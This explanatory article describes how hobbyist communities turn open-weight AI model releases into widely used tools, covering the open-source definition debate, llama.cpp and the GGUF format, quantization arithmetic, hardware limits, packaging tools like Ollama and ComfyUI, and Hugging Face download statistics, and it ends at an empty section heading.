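# How hobbyist communities turn AI research into widely used tools

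## The route from a published model to a common tool

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model that its developer publishes as a file for anyone to download. The file alone is of little use to most people, since running it may require specialised hardware and programming skill. Hobbyists have turned many such files into ordinary software by shrinking them, writing programs that run them, retraining them for narrower jobs and posting the results online, often within days of the original release. Someone with no technical knowledge can then use a model through an app, and may never learn which laboratory trained it.

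### Models, weights and tokens

A model consists of an architecture, which is a fixed sequence of arithmetic, and parameters, which are the numbers used in that arithmetic. Nearly all parameters are weights, which set how strongly one quantity inside the model affects another. A computer sets the weights through training, rather than a programmer choosing them. It runs the model on a vast collection of examples and, after each small batch, adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. The final weights hold what the model has learned, and anyone who has them and a program that does the arithmetic can use the model. Developers state a model's size as its number of parameters, so "7B" means seven billion parameters.

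A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. It uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. The runtime is the program that loads the weights and produces the output. It picks one of the possible tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the process, some hundreds of times for a reply of a few paragraphs. Image generators also consist of weights and arithmetic.

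Fine-tuning a model means resuming its training for a short time on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as medical letters or one illustrator's drawings. Unlike running the model, this changes its weights slightly, making it better at that narrower job. A person with one good graphics card can often fine-tune a smaller model in hours or days, whereas training a large model from scratch takes a data centre.

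### Closed, open-weight and open source

In *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026), Katie Steen-James of the Open Source Initiative, a nonprofit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, sorts models according to whether their developers release the training data, the weights or the code. Developers of closed models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, release none of these, and users send their requests to the company's computers. Developers of open-weight models release the weights, so users can run the models on their own machines, pay another company to run them, or fine-tune them on private data. Developers of fully open-source models also publish the training code and either the training data or a detailed description of it. Steen-James's example is Olmo, a language model from the research institute Ai2. Because its training data was public,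 researchers could add new information to it and observe how the model memorised or forgot that information, which would be impossible with the weights alone.

People argue over how much of this a developer must publish before calling a model "open", and they did so before any formal definition existed. Meta released the weights of its language model LLaMA and the code for running them on 24 February 2023, as PBS's *What's the difference between closed, open-source and open-weight AI* recounts, and the Open Source Initiative objected that the licence prohibited commercial reuse. In October 2024 the Open Source Initiative issued version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition, which says that people must be free to use, study, modify and share an open-source system for any purpose without asking permission. The developer must supply the parameters, the complete code, and enough information about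 the training data for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent" system. The developer may withhold data it cannot share if it describes them in full.

That last allowance, for secret training data, drew the most criticism. In *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of "Open Source AI"*, the security expert Bruce Schneier called the definition "terrible". He argued that training data are a neural network's source code because they program it, and that a definition of open source that allows secret source code defeats itself. *OSI board AMA at All Things Open* (Brockmeier, 2024) reports that the Initiative's board faced many questions of this kind at a conference the day after the announcement. In the questions and replies that accompany *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, the Initiative answers that machine-learning systems are not simply programs. The older software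 definition requires the form in which a programmer would prefer to modify the work, and the Initiative writes that nobody had a clear idea what that form was for AI.

Which side is right depends on what people want openness for. Schneier's case is stronger for study, as the Olmo experiment suggests, than for modification. People who change a model's behaviour mostly do so by fine-tuning the weights, and few of them could afford to retrain it even if they had all the data. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Open-source is NOT the same as open-weight*, replies that such tinkering falls well short of real customisation. He is right that fine-tuning cannot change everything, but it changes enough for most hobbyists. *Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026) found a camp of "pragmatists" on r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum about running models at home, who welcome any release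 they can use. The official wording may yet change, and the Open Source Initiative's *Open Source AI Salons* (2026) describes the first of a series of meetings on the definition's future. Meanwhile, "open-weight" is the safer term. It covers any model whose weights anyone may download, whether or not the data and code are also public.

### Who the hobbyists are

The word "hobbyist" covers people with different stakes. Many only post on forums, where they compare models and help one another with settings. On r/LocalLLaMA, casual users mix with enthusiasts and people who work in the industry. A much smaller number write the software the others depend on, and some of them end up starting companies.

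Georgi Gerganov's career shows how blurred the line between hobbyist and professional is. In March 2023 Gerganov published llama.cpp, a program for running LLaMA on a MacBook, with a note that it had been "hacked in an evening" and might not work. Willison (2026), in *ggml.ai joins Hugging Face to ensure the long-term progress of Local AI*, credits it with starting the movement to run language models at home. A small firm, ggml.ai, grew up around the program and in February 2026 joined Hugging Face, whose website is the most widely used place for publishing and downloading models. By then the work was hobbyist only in origin. Like the forum members, Gerganov had started with weights that somebody else had paid to train, and wanted to use them in a way their maker had not provided for.

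### Five steps

A model typically goes through five kinds of work between the laboratory and ordinary users. Hubs, sites such as Hugging Face or Civitai where people publish and download models, connect most of these kinds of work.

| Step | What it involves | Who usually does it | What it hands on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Publishing the weights, with a licence and some code | Companies, research institutes, universities | A large file that runs on laboratory equipment |
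| Conversion | Rewriting the model as a smaller or more portable file, often by quantization (storing each weight in fewer bits) | Volunteer developers, and forum members who upload converted copies | A file that common hardware and software can run |
| Packaging | Removing setup steps with installers, interfaces and default settings | Small firms and volunteer projects | A program that a non-programmer can use |
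| Adaptation | Fine-tuning the model, or training an adapter (a small add-on file that changes its behaviour) | Individuals, informal groups, some companies | New versions for narrower purposes |
| Hosting | Running the model on a server for other people | Companies, and individuals who rent machines | A website, app or bot whose users never touch the weights |

LLaMA went through the first two steps within weeks. Meta's own code needed Nvidia hardware and two specialised software packages. Gerganov's program stored each weight in four bits and needed none of these. Willison ran the 7B version on a laptop one night and the 13B version the next morning. He writes that other tools, notably Ollama and LM Studio, handled most of the packaging.

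The table shows a typical order, but the order can vary. One person may fine-tune the full-size weights before someone else converts the result, and a company can host a model on the day of its release, before any hobbyist has looked at it. Steps can also merge. Hugging Face and ggml.ai now aim for "single-click" integration between llama.cpp's file format and the software library that most laboratories use for their releases, which would make conversion nearly automatic when a model is released.

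Each time a model changes hands, some control over it passes to the next party. In *Responsibility follows control*, a July 2026 post on his site dri.es, Dries Buytaert, founder of the web-publishing software Drupal, points out that a closed provider controls the weights, access and updates itself, while open weights divide that control among strangers. The developer decides how to train and test the model and whether to publish it. The hub decides which checks to run on uploaded files, and whoever builds the final product decides what data and tools the model can reach. None of them can recall copies already in circulation.

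In a remark quoted by Willison (2026) in March, Gerganov explained why people struggle to find local models that work well for programming. A long chain of components, all from different parties, lies between the typed request and the result, and he said that at any given moment something in it is very probably "broken in some subtle way". A person who tries a new model on a laptop and gets poor answers may be seeing the effects of a bad conversion or a wrong default setting, and has no easy way to tell. This makes it harder to judge the original model's abilities from how it performs on people's own computers.

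A large part of a model's eventual audience comes through hosting. In its 2024 comments to the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, Hugging Face distinguished between available and accessible models. Anyone may download an available model, but many people lack the computer or the skill to use it. The company wrote that a hosted service with plenty of computing power "greatly increases the scale" of access, whether or not the weights are public. The distinction holds even though Hugging Face has an interest in making it, since its business rests on open weights and the argument draws attention to the risks of closed services.

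### Von Hippel's account of user innovation

Much of this work is unpaid, and the people who do it give the results away. Eric von Hippel of the MIT Sloan School of Management explained such behaviour long before anyone could download a language model. He set out the idea as von Hippel (2002), in *Open source projects as horizontal innovation networks*, and more fully as von Hippel (2007), in *Horizontal innovation networks*. He separates users, who gain from an innovation by using it, from manufacturers, who gain only by selling it. Networks made up of users alone can develop, produce and distribute a product when three conditions hold:

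1. At least some users have enough incentive to innovate.
2. At least some of them have an incentive to reveal, voluntarily, enough for others to reproduce what they made.
3. Users can make their own copies at a cost that competes with commercial production and distribution.

Users meet the first condition by solving their own problems. They know what they need and where existing products fail them, and this knowledge is hard to convey to a manufacturer. In the fields that von Hippel reviewed, from library software to mountain biking, between 10% and nearly 40% of the users surveyed had developed something for their own use, though several of the surveys covered expert users, who innovate more than most. On the second condition, von Hippel argues that innovators often lose almost nothing by sharing their ideas, which economists had long expected them to guard, and gain reputation or improvements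 that others send back. He points out that secrets typically leak within a year or so and that patents protect little in most industries.

Von Hippel's examples include the Apache web server and rodeo kayaks. In the mid-1990s, eight administrators who relied on the same server software pooled their fixes after its author left his job. The result, Apache, came to run about 70% of websites. Its users never needed a manufacturer because copying software costs almost nothing. Rodeo kayakers, who do spins and flips in white water, built their own boats for years because nobody sold suitable ones. Once the sport had grown, factories could make the boats more cheaply than enthusiasts could, and by 2002 people were buying about 50,000 a year from commercial makers. Von Hippel predicts that when only the first two conditions hold, users invent and firms take over production.

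Open-weight models fit this account well in the middle of the route. Gerganov wanted to run a language model on a MacBook, and the program he wrote to do it also worked for other MacBook owners. People post converted files and fine-tunes on hubs for anyone to download. Copying these files costs little, as does running them for those who already own a suitable computer. Fewer people own computers that can run larger models, so those models return to the kayak pattern, in which users work out what a model is good for and companies host it.

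This account does not hold for training. *From OSS to Open Source AI* (Ye and Zhou, 2026) compared about 1.4 million software projects on the code-sharing site GitHub with a similar number of models on Hugging Face. Where an organisation had published the model, almost 99% of the people who changed its files either belonged to that organisation or worked for Hugging Face. An earlier study by Dias and colleagues found that outsiders contributed 57% of the changes to company-owned software projects. The gap is too wide to be explained by the first figure counting people and the second counting changes. On GitHub, 43% of messages reported bugs and 28% suggested improvements, while on Hugging Face the largest share, 40%, came from people asking how to get a model to work.

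Ten practitioners interviewed by Ye and Zhou gave reasons why volunteers can't easily develop a model together. One described a "compute wall" and said their company had spent over $500 million in a year, 70% of it on computation, which no volunteer could afford. Others said the weights were an obstacle, because a programmer can read and judge a change to a line of code, but a change to billions of numbers looks like noise. Different groups of volunteers also can't each work on a separate layer of a network.

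Still, the 99% figure understates the role of hobbyists. Someone who fine-tunes a model normally publishes the result under a new name and so does not appear among the contributors to the original. Von Hippel's theory also covers this kind of work. His kayakers built their hulls from glass matting and liquid plastic bought from manufacturers, and he counted the boats as user innovations because users made every investment specific to them. Hobbyists use released weights in much the same way. The comparison fails on supply, because only a few firms can afford to train the strongest models, and one of Ye and Zhou's interviewees expected start-ups that depend on selling access to a model to keep theirs closed.

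So the laboratory's part is indispensable, but Hugging Face's 2024 comments suggest that it does not account for everything that follows. The company wrote that rapid distribution depends on a combination of whether the weights are available, how costly and difficult the model is to run, whether a product or hosted version exists, and how many people have heard of it. Releasing the weights settles only the first of these. The factors also seem to multiply more than add, because a model that nobody can run or nobody knows about will hardly spread however good it is, so no fixed share of the outcome belongs to any one of them. But an observer can hold the trained model constant and measure what a single step adds, by comparing how many people use the model before and after someone converts it or writes an installer, and by timing the lag between a capability's appearance at one step and at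 the next. For LLaMA, the lag from release to a version that ran on a laptop was at most five weeks, and nobody did any new training in between. This leaves open how much of the use that followed was due to Meta's research, and how much to a program written in an evening and the tools that others built around it.

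## Making research models run on ordinary computers

In early 2023 most home computers could not run LLaMA, mainly because it did not fit in their memory. A runtime goes through the model's weights every time it produces a token, and it can only do this at a tolerable speed if they all sit in fast memory. That means the memory on a graphics card or, usually more slowly, the computer's main memory. Eight bits make a byte, so the formula for the space the weights take up is:

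*memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per weight ÷ 8*

Laboratories usually release model weights at 16 bits each. At that precision, the smallest LLaMA model, with 7 billion parameters, takes 14 GB. Most gaming cards of the time had 8 or 12 GB of memory, and many laptops had 8 GB in total. At 4 bits per weight, the same model takes 3.5 GB, and the largest LLaMA, with 65 billion parameters, shrinks from 130 GB to about 33 GB.

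The runtime also needs memory for the "KV cache" (for keys and values), which stores intermediate results for every token in the conversation so that they do not have to be computed again for each new token. In the 7B LLaMA, the cache holds two sets of 4,096 numbers for each of 32 layers, or 262,144 numbers per token. At 16 bits each, they take up about half a megabyte, so a conversation at the model's limit of 2,048 tokens needs roughly 1 GB on top of the weights. Newer models accept much longer texts, and the cache grows with them. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), a community article on Hugging Face, tracks the best open-weight model that a 128 GB MacBook Pro can run. It reports that output slows by 30 to 50% once a conversation passes about 10,000 tokens, and that the larger models become marginal past 64,000.

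Using fewer bits per weight also makes a model faster, because the chip has less data to read from memory. An ordinary "dense" model uses every weight for every token, so the chip has to read about 40 GB per token for a 70B model at 4 bits. Apple's M4 Max can read 546 GB a second, which caps the model at about 14 tokens a second, and reported speeds are 8 to 12. A mixture-of-experts model gets around this limit by using only a few of its many sub-networks for each token. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B has 117 billion parameters but uses only 5.1 billion at a time, and it produces 40 to 60 tokens a second on the same chip. The whole model still has to be in memory, because the next token may need different sub-networks.

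### Quantization on four weights

Quantization stores each weight as a small whole number, plus a scale that a group of weights shares. For example, a group might contain the weights 0.12, −0.40, 0.31 and 0.05. A four-bit number can take 16 values, and the simplest scheme uses the whole numbers from −7 to 7. The largest weight, ignoring sign, is 0.40, so the scale is 0.40 ÷ 7, or about 0.057. Dividing each weight by the scale gives 2.10, −7, 5.43 and 0.88, which round to 2, −7, 5 and 1. The converter stores these four numbers and the scale. To use the weights, the runtime multiplies each number by the scale and gets 0.114, −0.400, 0.286 and 0.057.

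The weight of 0.31 suffers most. It lands almost halfway between two steps and comes back as 0.286, an error of 0.024. No error can be larger than half a step, which here is 0.029. The size of the step depends heavily on the number of bits, as the same four weights show at 8 and 2 bits:

| Original weight | After 8 bits (scale 0.40 ÷ 127) | After 4 bits (scale 0.40 ÷ 7) | After 2 bits (scale 0.40 ÷ 1) |
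|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.120 | 0.114 | 0 |
| −0.40 | −0.400 | −0.400 | −0.40 |
| 0.31 | 0.309 | 0.286 | 0.40 |
| 0.05 | 0.050 | 0.057 | 0 |
| Average error | 0.0005 | 0.009 | 0.065 |

In an example with four weights, storing them at 8 bits leaves them practically unchanged. At 4 bits they are slightly off, and at 2 bits two of them round to zero. This rounding harms a model less than one might expect, because each number the model computes is a sum over thousands of weights, and errors in opposite directions partly cancel.

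One unusually large weight can make rounding too coarse for its whole group. If the second weight were −4.00, the step at 4 bits would be 0.57, and both 0.12 and 0.05 would round to zero. Converters therefore work in small groups. The basic four-bit format in llama.cpp gives every 32 weights their own 16-bit scale, which adds half a bit per weight and makes real files somewhat larger than the formula suggests. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* lists the 27B model Qwen3.6, from the Chinese company Alibaba, at 15 GB in four bits. The formula gives 13.5 GB at 4 bits and 15.2 GB at 4.5.

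### How much quality the rounding costs

The file names on hubs usually show the number of bits, as in Q8, Q4 or Q2. For a dense model at Q4, *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* estimates a loss of 1 to 3 points on the Intelligence Index, which the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis computes from a range of tests. This is a rule of thumb, not the result of a controlled test, but the loss seems small for a file about a quarter of the size. The best model that fits on the laptop went from 10 points in May 2024 to 47 in May 2026, so three points are equivalent to perhaps a couple of months of progress.

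Below 4 bits, converters do better by storing different parts of the model at different precisions. DeepSeek V4 Flash has 284 billion parameters and would take 142 GB at 4 bits, too much for the laptop. A programmer who posts as antirez published an 80.8 GB version, which averages about 2.3 bits per weight. It stores the experts, which make up most of the file, at roughly 2 bits and the more sensitive parts at 8. The article describes the resulting loss of quality as slightly larger than for a dense model at 4 bits.

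DeepSeek V4 Flash leads Qwen3.6 27B by 47 points to 46 in the article's ranking, but Artificial Analysis tests the full-precision versions that companies host, not the quantized files that people run on laptops. If quantization hurts DeepSeek slightly more than Qwen, the two perform about equally on a laptop, and Qwen's file is less than a fifth of the size. This mismatch doesn't arise when a laboratory does the quantizing itself. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120B in a four-bit format, so people download the same file that testers score.

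### LLaMA's leak and llama.cpp

Researchers had shown in 2022 that large language models keep working after quantization, but few people outside laboratories had a strong model to try it on. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of LLaMA only to researchers who applied for them. About a week later somebody shared the files over BitTorrent and posted the link on the message board 4chan. Almost anyone could then download the weights, but few people had a computer that could run them.

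Gerganov published llama.cpp, the program he had "hacked in an evening", on 10 March, two weeks after Meta announced its model. It was written in plain C and C++ and ran on a laptop's processor. Meta's model and the idea of quantization already existed, and Gerganov combined them in a program for computers people owned.

The leak's importance is hard to judge. Without it, only researchers with legitimate access could have run llama.cpp, not the thousands of others who tried it that month. The next strong open-weight release would probably have led to similar activity later. Meta released the next version, Llama 2, to the public much more broadly in July 2023.

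### From format breakages to GGUF

Users of early versions of llama.cpp soon noticed that their model files kept going out of date. Besides the weights, a program needs the size and number of the layers, the vocabulary that turns text into tokens, and the quantization method to run a model. The first llama.cpp files used a format called GGML, which shared its name with Gerganov's underlying library. They contained some of this information but no version number, so a program could not reliably tell which layout it was reading. Whenever the developers changed the layout, older files stopped working, and users had to convert or download them again.

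A contributor called philpax described the resulting mess in *ggml : unified file format*, which proposed a replacement. According to the proposal, two kinds of language model file were then in circulation, an unversioned one and GGJT. The newer GGJT format had a version number and a layout that let the operating system map the file straight into memory, so a model could start without first copying everything. GGJT was on its third version, and the versions differed in their quantization formats. The proposal replaced several earlier requests from llama.cpp and from a separate project in the Rust programming language, whose users evidently had the same trouble.

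The outcome, in August 2023, was the GGUF format. Its specification, *gguf.md*, requires a single file to contain everything a program needs to load the model. Much of this information is stored as labelled entries, such as the number of layers. Developers can add an entry to record something new, and programs that do not recognise the label can ignore it. According to IBM's *GGUF versus GGML*, new GGML features tended to require manual adjustments and cause compatibility problems, whereas GGUF allows additions while older models keep working. Switching to GGUF still broke compatibility with existing GGML files. One volunteer wrote a script to convert them, but it could not always recover the vocabulary properly without the original model's files.

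GGUF solved the storage problem, but the weights do not contain the arithmetic. When a laboratory releases a model with an unfamiliar architecture, a developer has to rewrite its steps for llama.cpp, and a small mistake may go unnoticed because the model still produces fluent text. This was part of the reason Gerganov's team moved to Hugging Face in February 2026. In a passage that Willison quotes, the two teams call Transformers, Hugging Face's software library, the "source of truth" for model definitions, and give "quality control" as one reason for the planned integration. The move also put the main hub, the main library and the main home runtime under one company, although the code for the library and the runtime is open and others could continue it.

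### Who does the converting

To convert a model, a volunteer downloads the laboratory's files, runs a script that rewrites them as a full-size GGUF file, and then runs a second program that produces smaller copies, for example at 8, 5, 4 and 3 bits per weight. Some converters also run sample text through the full model to find out which weights matter most, so that the second program can round those more carefully. None of this requires training the model. It takes mostly storage, bandwidth and time, so one person can convert hundreds of models.

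The Darwin models show how many people rely on this work. VIDRAFT, a company in Seoul, made them by combining the weights of existing models, and Kim, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Darwin Family*, counted downloads up to 22 April 2026. They separated the company's own files from those of bartowski and mradermacher, two prolific converters on Hugging Face. The last column below is worked out from their figures:

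| Model | VIDRAFT's own files | bartowski's GGUF files | mradermacher and others | Share from outside the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin-27B-Opus | 14,000 | 22,000 | 8,500 | 69% |
| Darwin-35B-A3B-Opus | 9,000 | 14,500 | 6,000 | 69% |
| Darwin-31B-Opus | 6,500 | 8,000 | 3,000 | 63% |
| Four smaller models (4B to 9B) | 3,500 | 1,200 | 400 | 31% |
| Whole family | 33,000 | 45,700 | 17,900 | 66% |

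About two thirds of the roughly 96,600 downloads were of copies made by volunteers. One volunteer, bartowski, accounts for 47%, more than the company that made the models.

The difference between the large and small models fits the memory formula. At 16 bits, a 27B model needs 54 GB, which is too much for nearly every home computer, while a 4B model needs 8 GB, which many can manage. People have less reason to look for a conversion when the official file already fits. These figures cover only one family, though, and its small models had just 5,100 downloads in total. The counts also come from the developers themselves and measure downloads, not users. Someone who tries three sizes of the same model may be counted three times, and an automated system that fetches the official files every day inflates the official count. Some of the files in the "others" column may not be conversions at all.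 Even so, bartowski's share alone shows that many people use a file converted from the laboratory's upload rather than the upload itself.

*When Models Meet Users* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) concludes that memory limits still hold back local use of models and drive the adoption of quantization. The study sorted 662 Hugging Face complaint threads about 38 popular models by topic, sometimes giving one thread several labels. For general language models, the consumption of computing resources made up only 6.5% of the labels, while access and licensing made up 28%, with the Llama family the worst case. The 6.5% figure probably understates memory problems, because nearly all the threads come from the original models' pages. People with too little memory who know about conversions go to pages like bartowski's instead, so the sample misses them.

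They found that three years after the leak, people who wanted an official Llama model still had to request permission through a form, and many of the threads were about requests that had stalled or failed. Converted copies are available from other accounts, often without a form. So volunteers who set out to solve a memory problem may also have weakened the developer's control over who gets the model.

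### What home computers could not run in late 2026

The formula gives a quick estimate of what a given machine can handle. According to AI World, an 8 GB MacBook Air runs models of about 1.5 billion parameters, which are useful for narrow tasks, and a 64 GB laptop runs a 30-billion-parameter programming model at usable speed. Yotta Labs (2026), a computing vendor, recommends Qwen3.8 27B as the newest choice for a single graphics card. In a talk summarised by the conference site AI Engineer (2026), the speaker said that GLM 5.2, a model of 744 billion parameters, ran on a DGX Station, an under-desk workstation from Nvidia, or on a server with eight of Nvidia's 96 GB professional cards. The server has about twice the memory that the weights alone need, which leaves the rest free for long texts.

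| Model | Parameters | Size at 4 bits, by the formula | What it takes to run it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small model | 1.5 billion | under 1 GB | An 8 GB laptop |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 28 billion | 14 GB | One card with 24 GB or more |
| gpt-oss-120B | 117 billion | 59 GB | A 128 GB laptop |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 284 billion | 142 GB | A 128 GB laptop, at about 2 bits |
| GLM 5.2 | 744 billion | 372 GB | A DGX Station or eight professional cards |
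| Qwen3.8 2.4T | 2.4 trillion | 1,200 GB | Several servers working together |

Quantization cannot make the last model small enough for an ordinary computer. Yotta Labs puts it at over 400 GB even at a nominal 1 bit. The formula gives 300 GB, and the difference is probably due to parts that have to be stored at higher precision. Mistral's Large 4, which has a trillion parameters, would need 500 GB at 4 bits. A model that large is not necessarily strong, either. Downing (2026) reports in *Mistral's new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* that Large 4 scored 38 on the Intelligence Index, behind open models from four Chinese companies.

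*Caveman repurposes old mining rig for local AI* (Ferreira, 2026) describes an enthusiast who used mismatched graphics cards to turn an old cryptocurrency-mining rig into a machine with 72 GB of graphics memory, then ran a 120-billion-parameter model on it. At 4 bits per parameter, a model of that size takes about 60 GB. The cards sat in slots with very slow connections, but this didn't matter because the connections were only about 10% busy. In this kind of set-up, each card typically holds some of the model's layers and passes only small intermediate results to the next.

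Another project, Colibrì, keeps most of a model on disk until the runtime needs it. Ferreira (2026), in *Colibrì proof-of-concept gains frontier-level 1.5-TB AI model*, reports that it ran a 1.5 TB model on a computer with 25 GB of main memory, but slowly. GLM 5.2, for example, uses 40 billion active parameters for each token, or roughly 20 GB at 4 bits per parameter. A fast consumer drive reads about 7 GB a second, so if nothing were already in memory, each token would take around three seconds and a reply of a few hundred tokens about a quarter of an hour.

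For a single user, a much smaller model is still the sensible choice. *Best Personal AI Hardware* (rothgar, 2026) measured speed and electricity use on several machines in November and recommended Qwen3.6 35B, a mixture-of-experts model, for one person and Qwen3.8 27B for a team running several programming agents. Models of this size have improved a great deal even though the memory limit on Apple's laptops stayed at 128 GB from 2024 to 2026. Energy efficiency has also improved more through better models than through better chips. *Intelligence Per Watt* (Hazy Research, 2025), from a Stanford group, found that useful output per watt from local models rose 5.3-fold from 2023 to 2025, with better models contributing a factor of 3.1 and better chips a factor of 1.7.

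Models that run on ordinary computers still score well below the strongest ones. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the best Intelligence Index score at each level of hardware, using data up to 1 September. The best model that fits on one server is ten points below the top, and the best that fits on one graphics card is 23 points below. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* notes that Mozilla campaigns for open models and that its technology chief called the report partly advocacy. That ought to make the 23-point gap more believable, since a campaigner for open models would have little reason to exaggerate it.

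If the estimate of 1 to 3 points for four-bit rounding is about right, quantization explains very little of the shortfall, and most of it comes from models that do not fit on the card. Mozilla's scores also appear to come from full-precision tests, so someone running a quantized copy at home is probably a little more than 23 points behind. The price of hardware seems to be a bigger problem for developers than the quality of the models. In a survey of 1,411 developers by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData, 27% named high infrastructure or computing costs as a challenge, the most common answer, while 17% said that the models did not perform well enough.

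## What packaging adds

A converted model file that fits in a laptop's memory still needs software to run it. In the spring of 2023, someone who had downloaded a four-bit LLaMA also had to download llama.cpp's code, compile it, put the model in the right folder and type a command with several settings. Packaging removes chores like these without changing the weights, so the model is exactly as good as before. Any extra use must come from people who could not get through the setup or did not think it worth the trouble.

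### Four chores between a file and an answer

A research release is often a set of scripts in the programming language Python. To run, the scripts need a particular version of Python, a library that does the arithmetic, and Nvidia's software for running that library on a graphics card. If the versions do not match, the scripts stop with an error that a beginner cannot interpret.

The user also has to choose a file. A Hugging Face page may list twenty converted versions of one model, with names such as Q4_K_M and Q5_K_S. To pick one, the user has to know how much memory the computer has and how much the runtime needs besides the weights.

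The settings also have to match the hardware. When a model is too big for the graphics card, llama.cpp can put some of its layers on the card and leave the rest to the slower main processor. The 7B LLaMA at 4 bits takes 3.5 GB across 32 layers, or about 0.11 GB per layer, so a card with 2 GB free can hold at most 18 of them. Asking for 25 may crash the program, while asking for five makes it run more slowly than it needs to.

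People who set up everything else correctly can still get the prompt format wrong. Developers train chat models on conversations in which special markers show where the user's message ends and the reply begins, and different developers use different markers. If a program leaves the markers out or uses another model's, the model may continue the question instead of answering it, or write both sides of the conversation. Sometimes the answers just get a bit worse. Image generators don't have these markers, but they have their own settings, such as the number of steps the program takes to turn random noise into a picture.

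Hobbyists and small firms wrote tools that take over each of these chores:

| Chore | Image tools (Stable Diffusion web interface, ComfyUI) | Text tools (Ollama, LM Studio) |
|---|---|---|
| Installing dependencies | The web interface's start-up script downloads the right libraries. ComfyUI's Windows version comes with its own copy of Python. | An ordinary installer includes the runtime. |
| Choosing a file | A menu lists the models in a folder. | Ollama picks a file, usually a four-bit one, from the model's name. LM Studio marks the files that should fit the computer. |
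| Matching the hardware | Both can move parts of the model in and out of graphics memory. ComfyUI does so automatically. | Both estimate how many layers the card can hold. |
| Setting the prompt format | Boxes and sliders start at workable values. | The right markers come with the model. |

### Tools for pictures and tools for text

Stable Diffusion is a model that draws pictures from written descriptions. The start-up Stability AI and its academic partners released the weights in August 2022 with code that ran from the command line, so each attempt at a picture meant another command. Within days, a programmer who used the name AUTOMATIC1111 published an interface that opens in a browser, while the model runs on the user's own computer. It has one box for what the picture should show and another for what it should not. The user can also paint over a bad hand and have the model redraw only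 that part. Volunteers wrote add-ons that users could install from the same page.

ComfyUI, which another pseudonymous programmer published in January 2023, is harder for newcomers than a text box because it shows a diagram of connected boxes, each of which does one operation, such as loading the model or removing noise. But ComfyUI stores the whole diagram inside each picture it makes, so someone who likes a picture can drag the file into the program and get the settings that produced it. Once an expert has worked out a complicated sequence, people who couldn't have built it can run it.

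Ollama and LM Studio both appeared in 2023 and both use llama.cpp to run models. With Ollama, the user types one short command with a model's name, and the program downloads the model, loads it and starts a chat. LM Studio is a desktop program with a search box and a chat window. Both can also run as a local server, so other programs on the computer can send requests to the model much as they would to OpenAI. A programmer who has connected a note-taking app to ChatGPT can switch it to a local model by changing little more than an address.

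The popularity of these tools is weak evidence of what the packaging itself contributed, because they arrived alongside other changes that would have attracted users anyway. Stable Diffusion was the first strong image generator whose weights anyone could download, and it cost nothing per picture. Ollama and LM Studio were new when Llama 2 came out, and each later generation of models gave people more reason to run one at home.

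### How many people a few steps lose

Small chores could matter so much because people drop out at each one. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 60% of the people who try each of five steps get through it. Then 0.6⁵, or about 8%, finish all five. If a tool handles three of the steps, 36% finish, more than four times as many, even though the other two steps are no easier.

The calculation assumes that a person's success at one step has no bearing on the next, which is unlikely. Someone who can resolve a conflict between two versions of Python can probably also choose a file. At the other extreme, if the same 60% of people got through every step, 60% would finish whether there were five steps or two. Real setups lie between these cases, so with these numbers, removing three steps could increase the share who finish by anything from nothing to a bit over fourfold.

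The benefit also depends on which step a tool removes. If success at each step is independent, removing a step that 60% of people pass raises the number who finish by two thirds, while removing one that 95% pass raises it by about 5%. A tool that automates nine easy steps but leaves the one where people get stuck will not spread far. This calculation leaves out people who read the instructions and never start, and a one-line command may gain more users from that group than from people who would have failed partway through.

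### What download records show

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) measures how many downloads go through people who repackage other developers' models. It uses Hugging Face's complete download history from June 2020 to August 2025, excluding models with fewer than 200 downloads, which leaves 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads. It counts at most one download per user per day for each model, so that scripts repeatedly fetching the same file don't distort the figures.

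Old models can also distort download counts, because some software automatically downloads a particular model whenever its developers test a change, and nobody then uses the model. The main analysis therefore counts a download only if the model was less than a year old at the time. A revised version of *Economies of Open Intelligence* also tested a six-month limit and no limit. The broad trend in download concentration stayed the same, though old models had much more weight without a limit.

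Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, the account with the most downloads was lmstudio-community, which publishes ready-made versions of other developers' models for LM Studio. It had 16.4% of downloads. DeepSeek, whose R1 model made headlines around the world in January 2025, had 9.6% through its own account, and Alibaba's Qwen had 4.6%. The top ten also included comfy, which prepares files for ComfyUI and had 5.4%, and mlx-community, which converts models for Apple's chips and had 2.6%. Together, the three repackagers had about 24%.

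Longpre and colleagues describe this as a new layer of intermediaries between the laboratories and the users. That seems right, but the 16.4% is only the share of downloads that passed through one account. Nobody knows how many of those people would have found another copy without LM Studio, though many would have, since volunteers such as bartowski publish similar files. The account's files are also mostly quantized, so its share reflects conversion as well as packaging. However, the study leaves out much packaged use, because Ollama distributes models from its own website and its users do not appear in Hugging Face's records.

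As with the Darwin models, the counts measure downloads, not users. The revised version of the paper refers to usage share based on downloads, instead of the "market share" and "economic power" of the first version, and includes a warning against reading the figures as deployment or revenue. Four of the nine authors worked at Hugging Face, which supplied the records and has an interest in showing that the site matters. That is a reason to read the interpretation with care, though the counts would be hard to get from anyone else.

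Google's language model BERT and adetailer, a set of small models published by an individual, are tied at the top of the list for all years, with 2.9% each. Adetailer's models find faces and hands in a picture so that an add-on for the Stable Diffusion web interface can redraw them. The add-on downloads the models automatically, so most of the people behind those downloads never chose them and may not know they have them. The figure is a very poor measure of adetailer's popularity, but it shows how widely a popular interface can spread a file that would otherwise have interested only specialists.

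### Why companies try open models and then ship closed ones

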